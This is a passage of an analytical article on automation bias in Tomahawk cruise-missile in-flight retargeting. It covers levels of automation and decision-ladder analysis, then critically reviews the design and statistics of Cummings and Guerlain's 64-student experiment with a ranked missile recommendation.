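# Automation bias in Tomahawk in-flight retargeting: the experiments and what they show about reviewing automated strike plans

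## Redirecting a Tomahawk in flight and the meaning of automation bias

The Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile that US Navy ships and submarines fire at targets on land. Until 2004, a crew could not redirect a Tomahawk after launch, even if its target no longer mattered. In the early 2000s the Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a version that an operator could send to a different target in mid-flight. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how much of that decision a computer should make. In one experiment, 64 students chose a missile with and without a computer's ranking of the options, and the ranking was wrong for half of the students. The researchers were looking for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without seeking contradictory information or despite having it.

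### From fire-and-forget to in-flight control

The Tomahawk began as a carrier for nuclear warheads and only later became a conventional weapon. In *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, a 1995 article from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues explained that "fire-and-forget" was no longer enough for conventional strikes, because priorities shift as damage accumulates and air defences move once alerted. The planned solution was a two-way link through which missiles would send back data on their condition and, near the end of the flight, a picture of the target area. An operator who saw that one missile had already destroyed a building could then divert the next one.

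By the time of the Virginia and MIT work, the Navy's ambitions for the missile had grown. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain put its range at about 1,000 miles and reported that the Navy foresaw up to 128 missiles in a single strike. A strike is a set period in which missiles and other weapons are launched for a common objective. The Navy also wanted a new mission in which a Tomahawk would loiter, or circle over an area, until it received a target. This would often be an emergent target, one that appeared after launch and was not in the original plan.

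All this created a job that nobody had done. Designers of control systems usually start by watching people who are good at the work, but here there were none. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, another paper on the same design problem, calls such a field a "revolutionary domain," one with no established practice and no users. The first people tested in the experiments therefore could not have been experienced retargeting operators.

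The Tactical Tomahawk, or Block IV, entered the fleet in 2004. The Naval Air Systems Command's fact sheet, *Tomahawk*, says an operator can use the missile's satellite link to switch it to any of 15 alternate targets loaded in advance or send it to any GPS coordinates. The missile can also loiter, and its camera can show commanders the damage below.

Block V is the latest variant, and it keeps the in-flight target updates. Janes' *USN completes first Tomahawk Block V firings* describes it as a modernised and recertified Block IV with better navigation and more reliable communications. The conversion is still going on: Military + Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks RTX Raytheon to upgrade navigation, communications, and jam hardening* (2026) reported a $380.8 million order in January 2026 to recertify and modernise two more lots of missiles. So the Navy has both blocks, and both can take a new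 target in flight. (Whether it also has the anti-ship version, Block Va, is less clear. NAVAIR calls that one a future capability, while Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile* infers from a black-coated missile in a photograph that a destroyer fired one on 28 February 2026. A coating is thin evidence.)

The Tomahawk is in heavy use. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026) calls it the backbone of the Navy's deep-strike force and reports that the Navy requested 785 more after Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. DNA India's *Did US use expired missiles during Iran war?* cites a Washington Post count of more than 850 Tomahawks fired by US forces in four weeks of that war, or about thirty a day. Naval News does not report crews redirecting any of them.

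Much less is public about the operator's side. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* relays the manufacturer's announcement of a test meant to show that controllers at several fleet headquarters could redirect multiple missiles at once. A missile from the destroyer USS Gridley photographed battle damage, sent the image back, and loitered to await instructions. Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick (2012), in *User-Centered Design*, describe how APL helped redesign the screens of the shipboard weapons control system. Their list of the crew's top-level tasks includes keeping "positive control of weapons" and the work that follows launch, but they withhold the detailed task analysis for security reasons. Their account does not show whether the fielded software ranks missiles for the operator, the feature the students' experiment tested.

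### One retargeting, step by step

In a hypothetical strike, missiles are flying toward a bridge, a runway and a weapons depot, and another is loitering nearby. A surface-to-air missile launcher whose position was unknown begins to transmit. Headquarters sends its location to the operator over a data link as an emergent target, and the operator must choose a missile to redirect to it.

Most of the missiles in the air can be ruled out quickly. Some lack the fuel to reach the new target, and others carry the wrong warhead, such as one that scatters small bomblets when the job needs a single large charge. The rest are the candidate missiles, which can reach the target and meet its basic requirements. For a strike of 128 missiles, this search is long and tedious, though its rules are clear.

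Suppose three missiles could still be redirected to the launcher. The loitering missile is twelve minutes away from it, the one bound for the runway is five minutes away, and the one bound for the bridge is four, but the bridge is the most important target in the strike. The operator has to weigh speed, since the launcher may fire or drive off, against what each diversion would sacrifice. Diverting the runway missile leaves the runway without one unless the loitering missile takes its place, and LoPresto and colleagues warned that one diversion can set off a cascade of others in this way.

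Some of the information the operator needs may not be in any database. Suppose an intelligence report predicts that a second launcher will appear farther north within the half hour. Only the loitering missile can wait for it, so using that missile now could be a mistake even though doing so seems to sacrifice nothing. Cummings and Guerlain cite this kind of forecast as an example of information that programmers generally cannot build into the selection software in advance. The operator must also follow the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and against what a crew may use force. A launcher parked beside a hospital may be off limits regardless of the fuel readings.

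While the operator decides, each Tomahawk is flying at high subsonic speed, roughly nine miles a minute. Every minute on the old course burns fuel and may carry the missile farther from the new target, so each candidate has its own deadline for redirection. An operator who spends three minutes comparing the runway missile with the loitering one may find that only one of them is still available.

Once the operator has chosen a missile, they follow a set procedure to prepare the new instructions and send them. Sometimes a superior orders a particular missile onto a particular target, and the operator carries out only this procedure, without weighing the options.

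By 2012 the people at these consoles varied widely in experience. Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick report that APL interviewed dozens of active-duty sailors, and they contrast a senior chief who had 20 years on Tomahawk with an operator just out of basic classroom training. All of them also stood watches, trained and did maintenance, and the two engineers say fatigue was a likely result.

### Supervisory control, workload and situation awareness

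The coordinator mostly watches missiles and occasionally retargets one. Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes from time to time. LoPresto and colleagues built an early on-screen version of this job. Missiles that reported normally showed green, and those that had reached their targets showed blue. The coordinator did not need to act until something turned yellow or red, when the system offered a few well-understood responses.

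Whether a person can do this well depends partly on workload, the share of their limited attention and mental effort that the task takes up at a given moment. Workload tends to be uneven in supervisory control. An operator can spend an hour watching green symbols with almost no effort, then have to deal with two failures and an emergent target at the same time.

It also depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator perceives that a missile has stopped reporting. The operator then has to understand that the weapons depot, which needed two missiles, now has one, and anticipate that no backup launched from the ship can arrive before the aircraft due over the depot. An operator can do the first and still fail at the other two, especially with many missiles in the air.

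When the Navy commissioned the redesign that Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick describe, it asked for less workload and better situation awareness. They mention a questionnaire for each, the NASA Task Load Index and the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, both of which rely on people's own ratings. The two goals can conflict, because software that finds the right missile spares the operator from reading the fuel and warhead data, and an operator who hasn't read the data knows less about the strike. Cummings and Guerlain list this loss of awareness among the known drawbacks of automation. The APL engineers had met a related problem when they tried to draw recommended diversions on the same map as the real missiles. They worried that the coordinator would mistake the computer's proposals for what was actually happening, so they moved the proposals into separate panels.

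### Automation bias, complacency and justified reliance

In the launcher example, suppose the screen now marks the loitering missile as the best candidate. That missile has fuel and the right warhead, and no other target needs it. The operator has heard the report about a second launcher to the north but picks the marked missile anyway. This is an error of commission, in which an operator follows an automated recommendation that is wrong.

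An operator makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the automation did not signal, rather than by following bad advice. Suppose the runway missile's radio link has been failing for some minutes. The software checks fuel and position but not the quality of the link, so nothing turns yellow. Two status reports have failed to arrive, but the operator, who is waiting for a warning colour, doesn't notice.

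Cummings and Guerlain, drawing on earlier work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, define automation bias as operators' belief that computer-generated solutions are always correct, even in the face of conflicting data. This definition is too strong, since very few people would say that a computer is always right. An operator can act on a recommendation without believing this, out of haste or from a vague sense that the software must have taken the briefing into account. An experimenter who records which missile a person circled has also measured only a choice. The behavioural definition, accepting the answer without seeking contrary information or despite having it, is weaker and easier to test.

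Automation bias often appears together with complacency, and people confuse the two. A complacent operator trusts the system to run properly and monitors it too little. This may do no harm for a whole watch if nothing goes wrong, but it explains many errors of omission, including the missed radio fault above. An operator can also show automation bias while monitoring well. The operator who heard the report on the second launcher, remembered it, and still chose the marked missile was not complacent. The remedies also differ, because prompting operators to look at the screen more often won't help someone who has seen the contrary evidence and discounts it.

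It is harder to distinguish automation bias from sensible trust in a good aid. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, suppose the software picks the right missile in 95, and an operator working alone under time pressure picks it in 80. An operator who always follows the software makes 5 errors, compared with 20 for one who always ignores it. Following the software is the better policy, so the 5 errors alone don't show that the operator is biased.

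If the operator had already heard a briefing that contradicted the recommendation in 3 of those 5 cases, those 3 errors are due to automation bias. Someone who used the briefing properly, and never overturned a correct recommendation, would make only the other 2. Those 2 also count as errors of commission because the operator followed wrong advice, but nothing available at the time would have revealed the fault.

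Measuring automation bias therefore requires more than counting how often people follow wrong advice. Researchers also need to know that people had the contrary information and could have used it in the time available, and how well people do on the same problem without a recommendation. If they do equally badly without one, the errors come from the difficulty of the problem, not from the computer's advice.

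### Ten levels of automation

The opportunity for these errors depends on how much of the decision designers give the computer. Cummings and Guerlain used Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale of automation levels, as modified by Christopher Wickens and colleagues twenty years later.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
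| 2 | Offers the complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer selects to do so |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants |

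At level 1, the operator gets positions, fuel states and warhead types for every missile in the air and searches by hand for one to send to the launcher. Level 3 software narrows the list to the three candidates without ranking them. At level 4, it recommends the loitering missile, but the operator still has to give the order. A level 6 system announces that the loitering missile will divert in sixty seconds unless somebody stops it. At level 10, the system turns the missile toward the launcher without the operator's involvement.

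The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. At level 5, the missile is not retargeted if the operator is busy, confused or away from the console. At level 6, it goes to a new target unless the operator intervenes. If an operator needs four minutes to recall the briefing about the second launcher, the decision is only delayed at level 5, but at level 6 the missile is redirected before the operator remembers.

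APL had already sketched a similar range of choices for Tomahawk in 1995, without numbering the levels. Under what LoPresto and colleagues called manual control, close to level 1, the system would make no recommendations and only pass on the operator's commands. Under positive control, as at level 5, it would recommend diversions but execute none without explicit approval. Under passive control, which matches level 6, it would carry out the top-ranked action unless the operator overruled it. They thought passive control might suit a high-priority target that had lost its missile, or a missile about to pass the point where two routes divide. Under automatic control, like level 10, the system would reassign missiles continuously without an operator. They also suggested that a crew could change modes by situation, for example by allowing passive control after a missile failure and requiring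 positive control for everything else.

Errors of commission occur mainly in the middle of this scale, from about level 3 to level 6, where the computer gives advice and a person is free to reject it. Errors of omission can occur across a wider range of levels, wherever people leave monitoring to software. Assigning a single level to a retargeting can obscure differences between the separate tasks it involves. Cummings and Guerlain were content to let software find the candidate missiles but were unsure what level of automation to use for choosing among them.

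## Dividing the retargeting decision between operator and computer

To decide what to automate, Cummings and Guerlain mapped the whole retargeting decision on a decision ladder, a type of diagram that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1970s. At each step, they asked what the operator would no longer learn if a computer did the work.

### The decision ladder

A decision ladder shows the steps a decision requires, whether a person or a computer does them. Boxes stand for activities, such as comparing options, and ovals stand for states of knowledge, meaning what is known after an activity is finished. The left side goes up from the first alert to an understanding of the situation. The options are weighed at the top, and the right side goes down through planning to action.

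Naikar (2010), in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, traces the decision ladder to Rasmussen's studies of experienced workers in thermal power stations. When he had them talk through their decisions, they mostly stated or asked what they knew about the plant and their tasks, and said very little about how they reached a conclusion. They seemed to know what was going on in familiar jobs and reasoned at length only about unfamiliar problems. Rasmussen's ladder allows for both, with a full route for newcomers and for experts facing unfamiliar problems, and shortcuts across the middle for experts on familiar jobs.

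The table below follows Cummings and Guerlain's ladder for retargeting and applies it to the hypothetical surface-to-air missile launcher, with its three candidate missiles.

| Activity | What the operator knows afterwards |
|---|---|
| Identify the target | A launcher is transmitting from a known position and needs a missile |
| Find the candidates | Given the limits on fuel and warhead, three missiles can do the job |
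| Observe how missiles and targets are paired | One candidate is bound for the bridge and one for the runway; the third is loitering |
| Evaluate the options | The bridge missile is fastest, but the bridge is the most important target |
| Predict the consequences | Using the loitering missile leaves nothing for a second launcher in the north |
| Choose a missile | The runway missile should go |
| Prepare and send the order | The missile has its new instructions |

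An operator may go around the top of the ladder several times, because predicting what would be lost by one diversion can make another look better. They also have to compare the likely outcome with the goals of the strike, which may have changed since launch.

Unlike Rasmussen, who had watched people work, Cummings and Guerlain had no Tomahawk retargeting operators to observe, so their ladder shows the steps that the task seemed to require. A practised crew might later have found a different way to do the task.

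### Shortcuts and the knowledge they bypass

When a superior has already picked the missile, the operator takes a shortcut on the decision ladder, going straight from identifying the target to preparing the order. Automation also creates a shortcut when the software picks the loitering missile. The software still compares fuel, distance and priorities, but the operator sees only which missile it chose.

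At level 10, the shortcut goes along the bottom of the ladder, from the target's appearance to the missile's turn, and the operator does not need to know about the steps in between. At level 4, it goes from the target's appearance to a recommended missile. The operator still gives the order, but may never learn that the runway missile could have arrived seven minutes sooner or that only the loitering missile can wait.

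This affects how an operator uses the intelligence report about the second launcher. An operator who has worked through the options knows that using the loitering missile would leave nothing to meet the new threat, so the report bears on the choice. An operator who has seen only the recommendation may remember the report but not see why it counts against using that missile. The computer can also lack information that the operator has, and Cummings and Guerlain point out that this information will play no part in its choice.

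An expert's shortcut is less risky in this respect, because experienced workers skip steps based on similar cases they have seen and can return to slower reasoning when something looks odd. A Tomahawk operator who has always received a ready answer may lack that experience.

Cummings and Guerlain placed confirmation that the right missile has been selected near the bottom of their ladder, as the last state of knowledge. They worried that at level 5 or 6, an operator who had skipped the earlier steps would accept the computer's choice whether or not it was right.

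Something like this may have happened with the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile in 2003, when Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that crews usually left the system in its automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject a launch. They attribute the crews' failure to veto the launches partly to automation bias. But Patriot radars were also showing false targets, and the Army admitted that it had no standard for training crews. Even an unbiased crew could have failed to tell a real aircraft from a false target in 15 seconds.

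A ladder of automation levels can show only that an operator need not acquire some piece of knowledge. A careful operator who is given a recommendation might still read the rest of the screen. An experiment is needed to find out whether people do so under time pressure.

### The argument for automating the search but not the choice

Cummings and Guerlain's case rests on five claims:

1. Finding the candidates follows fixed rules about such things as fuel and warheads, and a computer can apply them.
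2. An operator who skips this search misses nothing that a later step requires.
3. Choosing among the candidates has no fixed rule, because it is ambiguous which missile is "optimal."
4. The choice may depend on facts that the operator has and the algorithm lacks.
5. An operator who receives a ready-made choice may bypass knowledge that is critical to the mission.

Based on the claims about the search, the researchers recommended automating it to at least level 7, with software selecting the candidates and then informing the operator. They ruled out level 6 and above for the choice because of the claims about that step, but did not settle which lower level was best. They suspected that even a level 4 recommendation could do harm.

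The case for automating the search is strong, since nobody could check 128 missiles by hand in the time available, but the filter can hide missiles the operator would want to know about. Suppose it rejects a fourth missile that is close to the launcher because the warhead would damage the launcher without destroying it. If the three candidates then drop out, a commander might well prefer a poor warhead to no missile at all, but the operator doesn't know the fourth missile is there. Or suppose the filter has a faulty fuel reading and drops a missile that could have reached the target. The operator can hardly notice the mistake, because a wrongly rejected missile looks the same as a rightly rejected one. Automating the search therefore leads to errors of omission. Operators could guard against them if the display let them check why a missile was missing, which would take much less effort than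 searching by hand.

The claim that the choice has no fixed rule is harder to defend. Programmers can write a rule for "best" if somebody decides how much weight to give each consideration. Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing assignment of Tomahawk cruise missile missions to firing units*, work on strikes before launch and assume that the missile's variants can be ranked for each task by ability and cost-effectiveness. Cummings and Guerlain's claim still has some support, because somebody must set the weights in advance. A formula that gives most weight to speed will recommend diverting the missile assigned to the bridge even when the commander cares most about the bridge, unless the formula also gives enough weight to the target's priority.

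### Can programmers encode the missing facts?

The argument depends mostly on the claim about missing facts. Cummings and Guerlain's examples are the forecast of another target, which they say generally "cannot be programmed into a computer algorithm," and a missile whose communications are degrading.

The communications example is weak. The missiles report their condition by radio, so software can count missing reports and lower the ranking of any missile that has stopped sending them. If an aid doesn't account for a failing link, its designers omitted that check and could add it.

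A forecast is more difficult, though the calculation is simple. Suppose that destroying the second launcher is worth 10 points and only the loitering missile can do it, while sending the runway missile to the first launcher loses 7 points because the runway then survives. If *p* is the probability that the second launcher appears, holding the loitering missile back is worth 10*p* points, so the operator should keep it in reserve if *p* is above 0.7. But *p* is hard to estimate. An intelligence analyst who writes that a launcher will "probably" appear might mean 0.6 or 0.8, which lead to opposite recommendations. The point values are just as uncertain, and somebody has to supply them while the missiles are flying.

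Navy researchers had already found a way to give some weight to future needs. *Optimizing Tomahawk Strikes* (Brown, Newman and colleagues, 2005) describes planning tools from the Naval Postgraduate School that aim to carry out each strike efficiently while "retaining residual firepower" on ships and submarines for later use. The aid that Cummings and Guerlain tested also took account of how much longer a missile could loiter. But these are general allowances, and neither would respond to a report that a particular launcher is about to appear in a particular place.

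Software that reads text reports would narrow this gap. In the early 2000s, someone would have had to put the forecast into a form the algorithm could use. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can now pick out the place and time from the report and pass them to the software that ranks the missiles. The original claim that such information cannot be programmed therefore no longer holds in general.

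A narrower version of the argument for giving the operator part of the decision still holds. A language model can use only the reports it receives, while an operator may also learn something from a spoken briefing or a telephone call. The model would also have to turn "probably" into a number, and its number would be as much a guess as a person's. It can also misread a report or overlook the most important sentence.

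Such software could make automation bias harder to avoid. With a fixed formula, an operator can learn that the ranking never includes intelligence reports and must always be checked against them. If the software reads most reports, the operator has to find out whether it read a particular one, and is more tempted to assume that it did. The aid would probably give wrong advice less often, but the operator might catch a smaller share of the mistakes. Cummings and Guerlain's experiment cannot show whether this would happen, because their aid used a fixed formula.

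Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gives a more defensible version of the premise. She argues that automation works well when its algorithm is correct and covers all the known constraints, but becomes brittle when a decision requires knowledge the algorithm doesn't include. She adds that the world is too unpredictable for any algorithm to be right every time. This is surely true, but people aren't right every time either, so the useful comparison is between the same operator's decisions with and without a recommendation.

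The ladder cannot supply that comparison, but other designers have found it useful. Cummings and Guerlain believed that nobody had yet discussed using it to plan automation. *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, a later study that models the automatic parts of a camera, describes the ladder as the more typical way to represent automation within Rasmussen's wider method. In *Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination*, Li and Burns (2017) added a layer to the ladder to show which parts of financial trading the trader handles and which the machine handles. According to Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick, the APL team that helped redesign the Tomahawk control system also worked step by step, setting out an approach to automation for each subtask before designing any screens.

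Even with a good map of the decision, the designer still has to judge how much to automate each step. Cummings (2014) wrote in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that engineers had recognised the problem of dividing work between people and computers more than 60 years earlier and had made little progress on it.

### The two displays and their level numbers

Cummings and Guerlain addressed the open question about the choice by comparing two displays, both printed on paper. Each was a decision matrix, a table with the redirectable missiles down the side and the targets across the top. A red column marked the emergent target, and a shaded cell with a "D" marked a missile's current target. If a missile could be redirected to a target, the cell showed how long the operator had left to decide; otherwise it was blank. Rows at the bottom showed whether any target was short of missiles.

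In the published example, three of the four missiles can go to the emergent target, and the operator has ten minutes to decide on one of them, nine on another and six on the third. The plain version of the matrix gives the operator this filtered list, and the operator has to work out which missile is best.

The other version added a small circle beside each candidate, black for the best fit and white for a poor one. The computer calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and the missile's ability to loiter. This ranked recommendation left the other candidates and their deadlines on the page, so an operator who doubted the black circle could still compare them.

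The manuscript calls these two alternatives levels 1 and 2. Cummings's 2004 conference paper for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics calls them levels 3 and 4. Levels 3 and 4 fit the ten-level scale better. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, as the filtered list does, and at level 4 it suggests one, as the black circle does.

The manuscript's level 1 has a reasonable explanation. Cummings and Guerlain treat the search as a separate task at level 7, and someone with only the filtered list gets no help with the remaining choice. Level 2 is harder to explain, because on the scale printed in the manuscript, a level 2 computer offers the complete set of options without marking one as the best. The manuscript is also inconsistent in giving a list of the best three missiles as an example of level 4.

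Later papers also do not place filtering at a single level of automation. In discussing two displays for assigning missiles to missions, Cummings and colleagues put simple filtering at level 2 and a search that narrows the options at level 3.

Everyone in the experiment had help from a computer, although "level 1 against level 2" suggests that some people did not. Software had already removed the impossible pairings from the matrix they all used. The experiment can therefore show whether a ranked recommendation helps or hurts people who already have a filtered list, but not whether the filter itself helps.

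## Testing a ranked recommendation: the 64-student experiment

The two displays differed only in the circles. Cummings and Guerlain wanted to decide whether to keep the circles before building a working simulator, so they ran a quick test on paper. They cited a study that found paper and computer prototypes give similar usability results. But that study was about web pages, and usability tests mostly measure whether people can find and understand what is in front of them. The finding may not apply to whether people will overrule a display's recommendation, which paper could make easier or harder.

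### The students and their two decisions

The researchers recruited 70 undergraduates from a University of Virginia course on human-machine interfaces. Training took about an hour and a half and included a slide presentation and six practice sessions. The students then took a quiz to check that they knew the symbols and could read the matrix. Six did badly and dropped out, leaving 64. Because the remaining students had shown they could read the matrix, an inability to read it is a less likely explanation for why some later circled a wrong missile.

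Each student then made two decisions, with a break of about five minutes between them. For each decision, they listened to a briefing, looked at a map of missiles and targets projected at the front of the classroom, and circled one missile on a printed matrix. Other students timed them with stopwatches. Only one of the two matrices had the computer's circles on it. Some students saw the circles first and others second, so that practice would not favour either display.

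In the session with the circles, half of the students received intelligence that the ranking formula could not take into account and that made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice. For the other half, the top-ranked missile was right. If every student completed both sessions, the experiment produced 128 decisions: 64 without circles, 32 with good advice and 32 with bad advice.

So each student received advice from the computer only once during the test and had no chance to learn from results how often it was wrong, as a crew would over months. Their expectations must have come from the training, and Cummings and Guerlain do not report whether the circles were always right in the six practice sessions. If they were, the students had some reason to trust them. The course may have made the students less trusting, since people studying human-machine interfaces are more likely than most to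 have heard that automated advice can fail.

The time pressure was mild. The deadlines were printed on a sheet, so a six-minute deadline did not count down while the student thought, and the researchers mention no time limit. In their later review of the field, Cummings and colleagues list this experiment among several laboratory studies of automation bias and write that all of them involved time pressure. Being timed by a classmate with a stopwatch does create some pressure, but far less than watching a missile fly past the point where it could have turned.

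### Reading the matrix and overruling it

The researchers' published example of the matrix shows a strike on eight planned targets, including a bridge, a runway and a weapons depot, plus a surface-to-air missile site that has just appeared. Eleven missiles are assigned to the planned targets, which is the number required. The missile site requires one missile, but none is assigned to it. An operator can redirect only four of the eleven.

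A student first looks down the red column for the three candidates. The fourth missile, whose cell is blank, has an S in its code where the target has a U. The letters probably stand for submunitions (small bomblets) and a unitary warhead (a single large charge). The student then looks along each candidate's row for the shaded "D", which marks the target that would lose its missile. Redirecting a missile usually just moves the shortage to another column, so the student has to decide where it would do the least damage.

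Here is a smaller, invented matrix. A mobile radar has just appeared, and three of the four missiles can reach it. The black circle marks the computer's first choice, the half-filled circle its second and the white circle its third.

| | Mobile radar (emergent) | Fuel dump | Factory | Command post | Vehicle park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile 1 | ● 7:00 | D | 6:30 | | |
| Missile 2 | ◐ 5:00 | | D | 4:30 | |
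| Missile 3 | ○ 4:00 | 3:30 | | D | |
| Missile 4 | | | | | D |

Suppose that destroying the radar is worth 8 points, the fuel dump 2, the factory 5 and the command post 9. A simple formula can score each candidate by taking the value of the radar and subtracting the value of the target that would lose its missile. Missile 1 scores 8 − 2 = 6, missile 2 scores 8 − 5 = 3, and missile 3 scores 8 − 9 = −1. The circles follow this order. (The students' circles came from a fuller formula.)

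Now a report arrives that aircraft have already destroyed the command post. Diverting missile 3 therefore sacrifices no target, and its score rises to 8. This makes it the best choice, but the white circle beside it stays the same because the formula still uses the command post's original value of 9. A student who circles missile 1 hits the radar and the factory for 13 points, while one who circles missile 3 also hits the fuel dump, for 15. Students have four minutes to notice this before missile 3 is no longer available.

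This example has a right answer because it comes with agreed values. Cummings and Guerlain had argued that the choice among candidates has no fixed rule, but marking 128 answers right or wrong requires one. They don't explain how they decided which missile was correct in each scenario. When the circles gave good advice, the correct missile was by definition the formula's first choice. A student without the circles might reasonably have preferred to keep a loitering missile in reserve and still lost the mark. With the circles, the same student could see which missile the formula favoured. Some of the benefit of good advice might therefore be agreement with the experimenters rather than better judgement.

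The same problem affects the sessions with bad advice. A student could have weighed the intelligence and still concluded that the top-ranked missile was best. That would be a plain mistake if the intelligence was as decisive as the report that the command post had been destroyed, but it might be a reasonable difference of opinion if the intelligence was more like a forecast that another target would "probably" appear.

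### Faster decisions without a clear gain in accuracy

The circles made the students decide faster (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001, partial eta squared = .374). F compares the average difference in decision time between the displays with and without circles with how much that difference varied from student to student. If the circles had no effect, F would usually be near 1, and the probability of a result at least this extreme would be below .001. The partial eta squared means that the display accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in decision time that remains after removing consistent differences in speed between students.

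Cummings and Guerlain do not report the decision times, so the circles could have saved five seconds or two minutes, but their statistics give a rough estimate of how consistent the saving was. Dividing the square root of F (6.1) by the square root of 64 gives 0.76, so the average saving was about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the students' individual savings. If those savings followed a bell curve, about 78 percent of the students were faster with the circles. Decision times rarely follow a bell curve closely, but a few quick students would not account for an effect this large.

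Accuracy did not clearly differ between decisions made with and without the circles (p = .222, well above the usual threshold of .05). The circles could still have affected accuracy, because the comparison combines good and bad advice. Good advice could have raised accuracy while bad advice lowered it by a similar amount.

The balance also depends on how often the computer is wrong, and here the researchers chose to make it wrong half the time. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that students are right 75 percent of the time without circles, 87.5 percent with good advice and 62.5 percent with bad advice. If half of the advice is bad, their accuracy with the circles averages 75 percent, exactly the same as without them. If one recommendation in twenty is bad, it averages about 86 percent, and the circles are well worth having. A test with half of the advice deliberately spoiled can't tell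 a designer which to expect in service. (It isn't meant to. Researchers need plenty of bad advice in order to see how people respond to it.)

Among the decisions with circles, students who got bad advice were less accurate than those who got good advice (p = .024). The claim of automation bias rests on this result. According to Cummings and Guerlain, students generally chose correctly when the recommendation was correct, and made more wrong choices when it conflicted with other information they had been given. They show the numbers of right and wrong answers only as bars in a chart. Their manuscript was under review at the journal *Cognition, Technology and Work*, and no published version that gives the counts is easy to find. The chart's scale stops at 30, so some students in each half must have been wrong, but the size of the drop is unknown.

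### Bad advice or a harder problem

The students given bad advice also had a harder problem, because they had to remember an extra piece of intelligence, see that it affected the choice and work out how. Some people would fail at this even with no circles on the page.

A better comparison would give the same contrary report to people with and without the circles. The table below uses invented numbers to show why. When the report contradicts the ranking, students with circles do equally badly in both of the lower rows, so only the results without circles can distinguish the explanations.

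| | With circles | Without circles |
|---|---|---|
| No contrary report | 28 of 32 right | 28 of 32 right |
| Contrary report, if the circles cause the errors | 20 of 32 right | 28 of 32 right |
| Contrary report, if the problem is simply harder | 20 of 32 right | 20 of 32 right |

Cummings and Guerlain report only the comparison down the left-hand column. They mention the contrary intelligence only for the sessions that had circles, and they don't say whether students faced anything similar in the other session. Either the experiment has no data for the two most important cells, or the researchers had the data but did not publish accuracy separately for those students.

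Another study, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, included this kind of control. It compared people's performance on exactly the same events with and without an automated aid, and found that at least the errors of omission came from having the aid, not from a general tendency toward complacency. People with the aid also did modestly better on the events where it did not fail. The study used a different task and its finding about errors concerns missed problems, so it can't replace the control missing from the Tomahawk experiment, but it shows that the experiment could have included one.

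The experiment's best evidence for automation bias is indirect and comes from the decision times. Harder problems usually take longer, so if many of the students with bad advice had noticed the conflict and struggled with it, they should have taken longer than the students with good advice. Cummings and Guerlain found no significant difference in time. It seems more likely that some of the students with bad advice saw the black circle, circled that missile and moved on. This evidence is weak because, with 32 students in each half, a test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

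The researchers also reported only how many answers were right or wrong, not which missiles the students circled, so the results can't distinguish an error of commission from an ordinary mistake. The published example has three candidate missiles, so a student given bad advice could wrongly circle either the computer's first choice or the other incorrect missile. Suppose 12 of the students given bad advice were wrong. If 11 of them circled the computer's first choice, they were probably following its advice. If 6 circled the first choice and 6 the other missile, confusion would be the better explanation.

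A student who followed the black circle might have forgotten the report or not realised that it affected the choice, rather than discounted it. The circle was on the page, but the scenario came in a spoken briefing, so a student who forgot part of it had nothing to check. A written copy of the report would help a student who forgot it, and a display that linked the report to the missile concerned would help one who missed its relevance. A student who remembered and understood the report but trusted the computer more would need neither. Asking the students a few questions after the session could have distinguished these cases.

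It is also somewhat unclear what the students were told. Cummings and Guerlain call the contrary information intelligence when they describe the design, but in the results they write of a recommendation that "conflicted with other instructions." Students would have to weigh intelligence against the recommendation, but they would be expected to obey an instruction, such as an order to keep a certain missile back, and a student who broke one probably forgot it.

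### McNemar's test and what it compared

Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test for both of their accuracy results. The test is for paired yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the same student was right with the circles and without them. It ignores students who were right both times or wrong both times, and compares the number who were right only with the circles to the number who were right only without them. Suppose these numbers were 12 and 6. If the circles made no difference, each of these 18 students would be equally likely to fall into either group, as in 18 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would then occur about 24 percent of the time, so p is about .24.

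The test suits the comparison that gave p = .222 if the same students used both displays. It doesn't suit the comparison that gave p = .024, because different students got the good and bad advice, so there were no pairs to compare.

The usual choice for two separate groups is a chi-square test. Take the invented counts from the table above, in which 28 of 32 students are right with good advice and 20 of 32 with bad advice. Altogether 48 are right and 16 are wrong. If the quality of the advice made no difference, each half should have about 24 right and 8 wrong, so every count is off by 4. The test squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

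16/24 + 16/24 + 16/8 + 16/8 = 5.33

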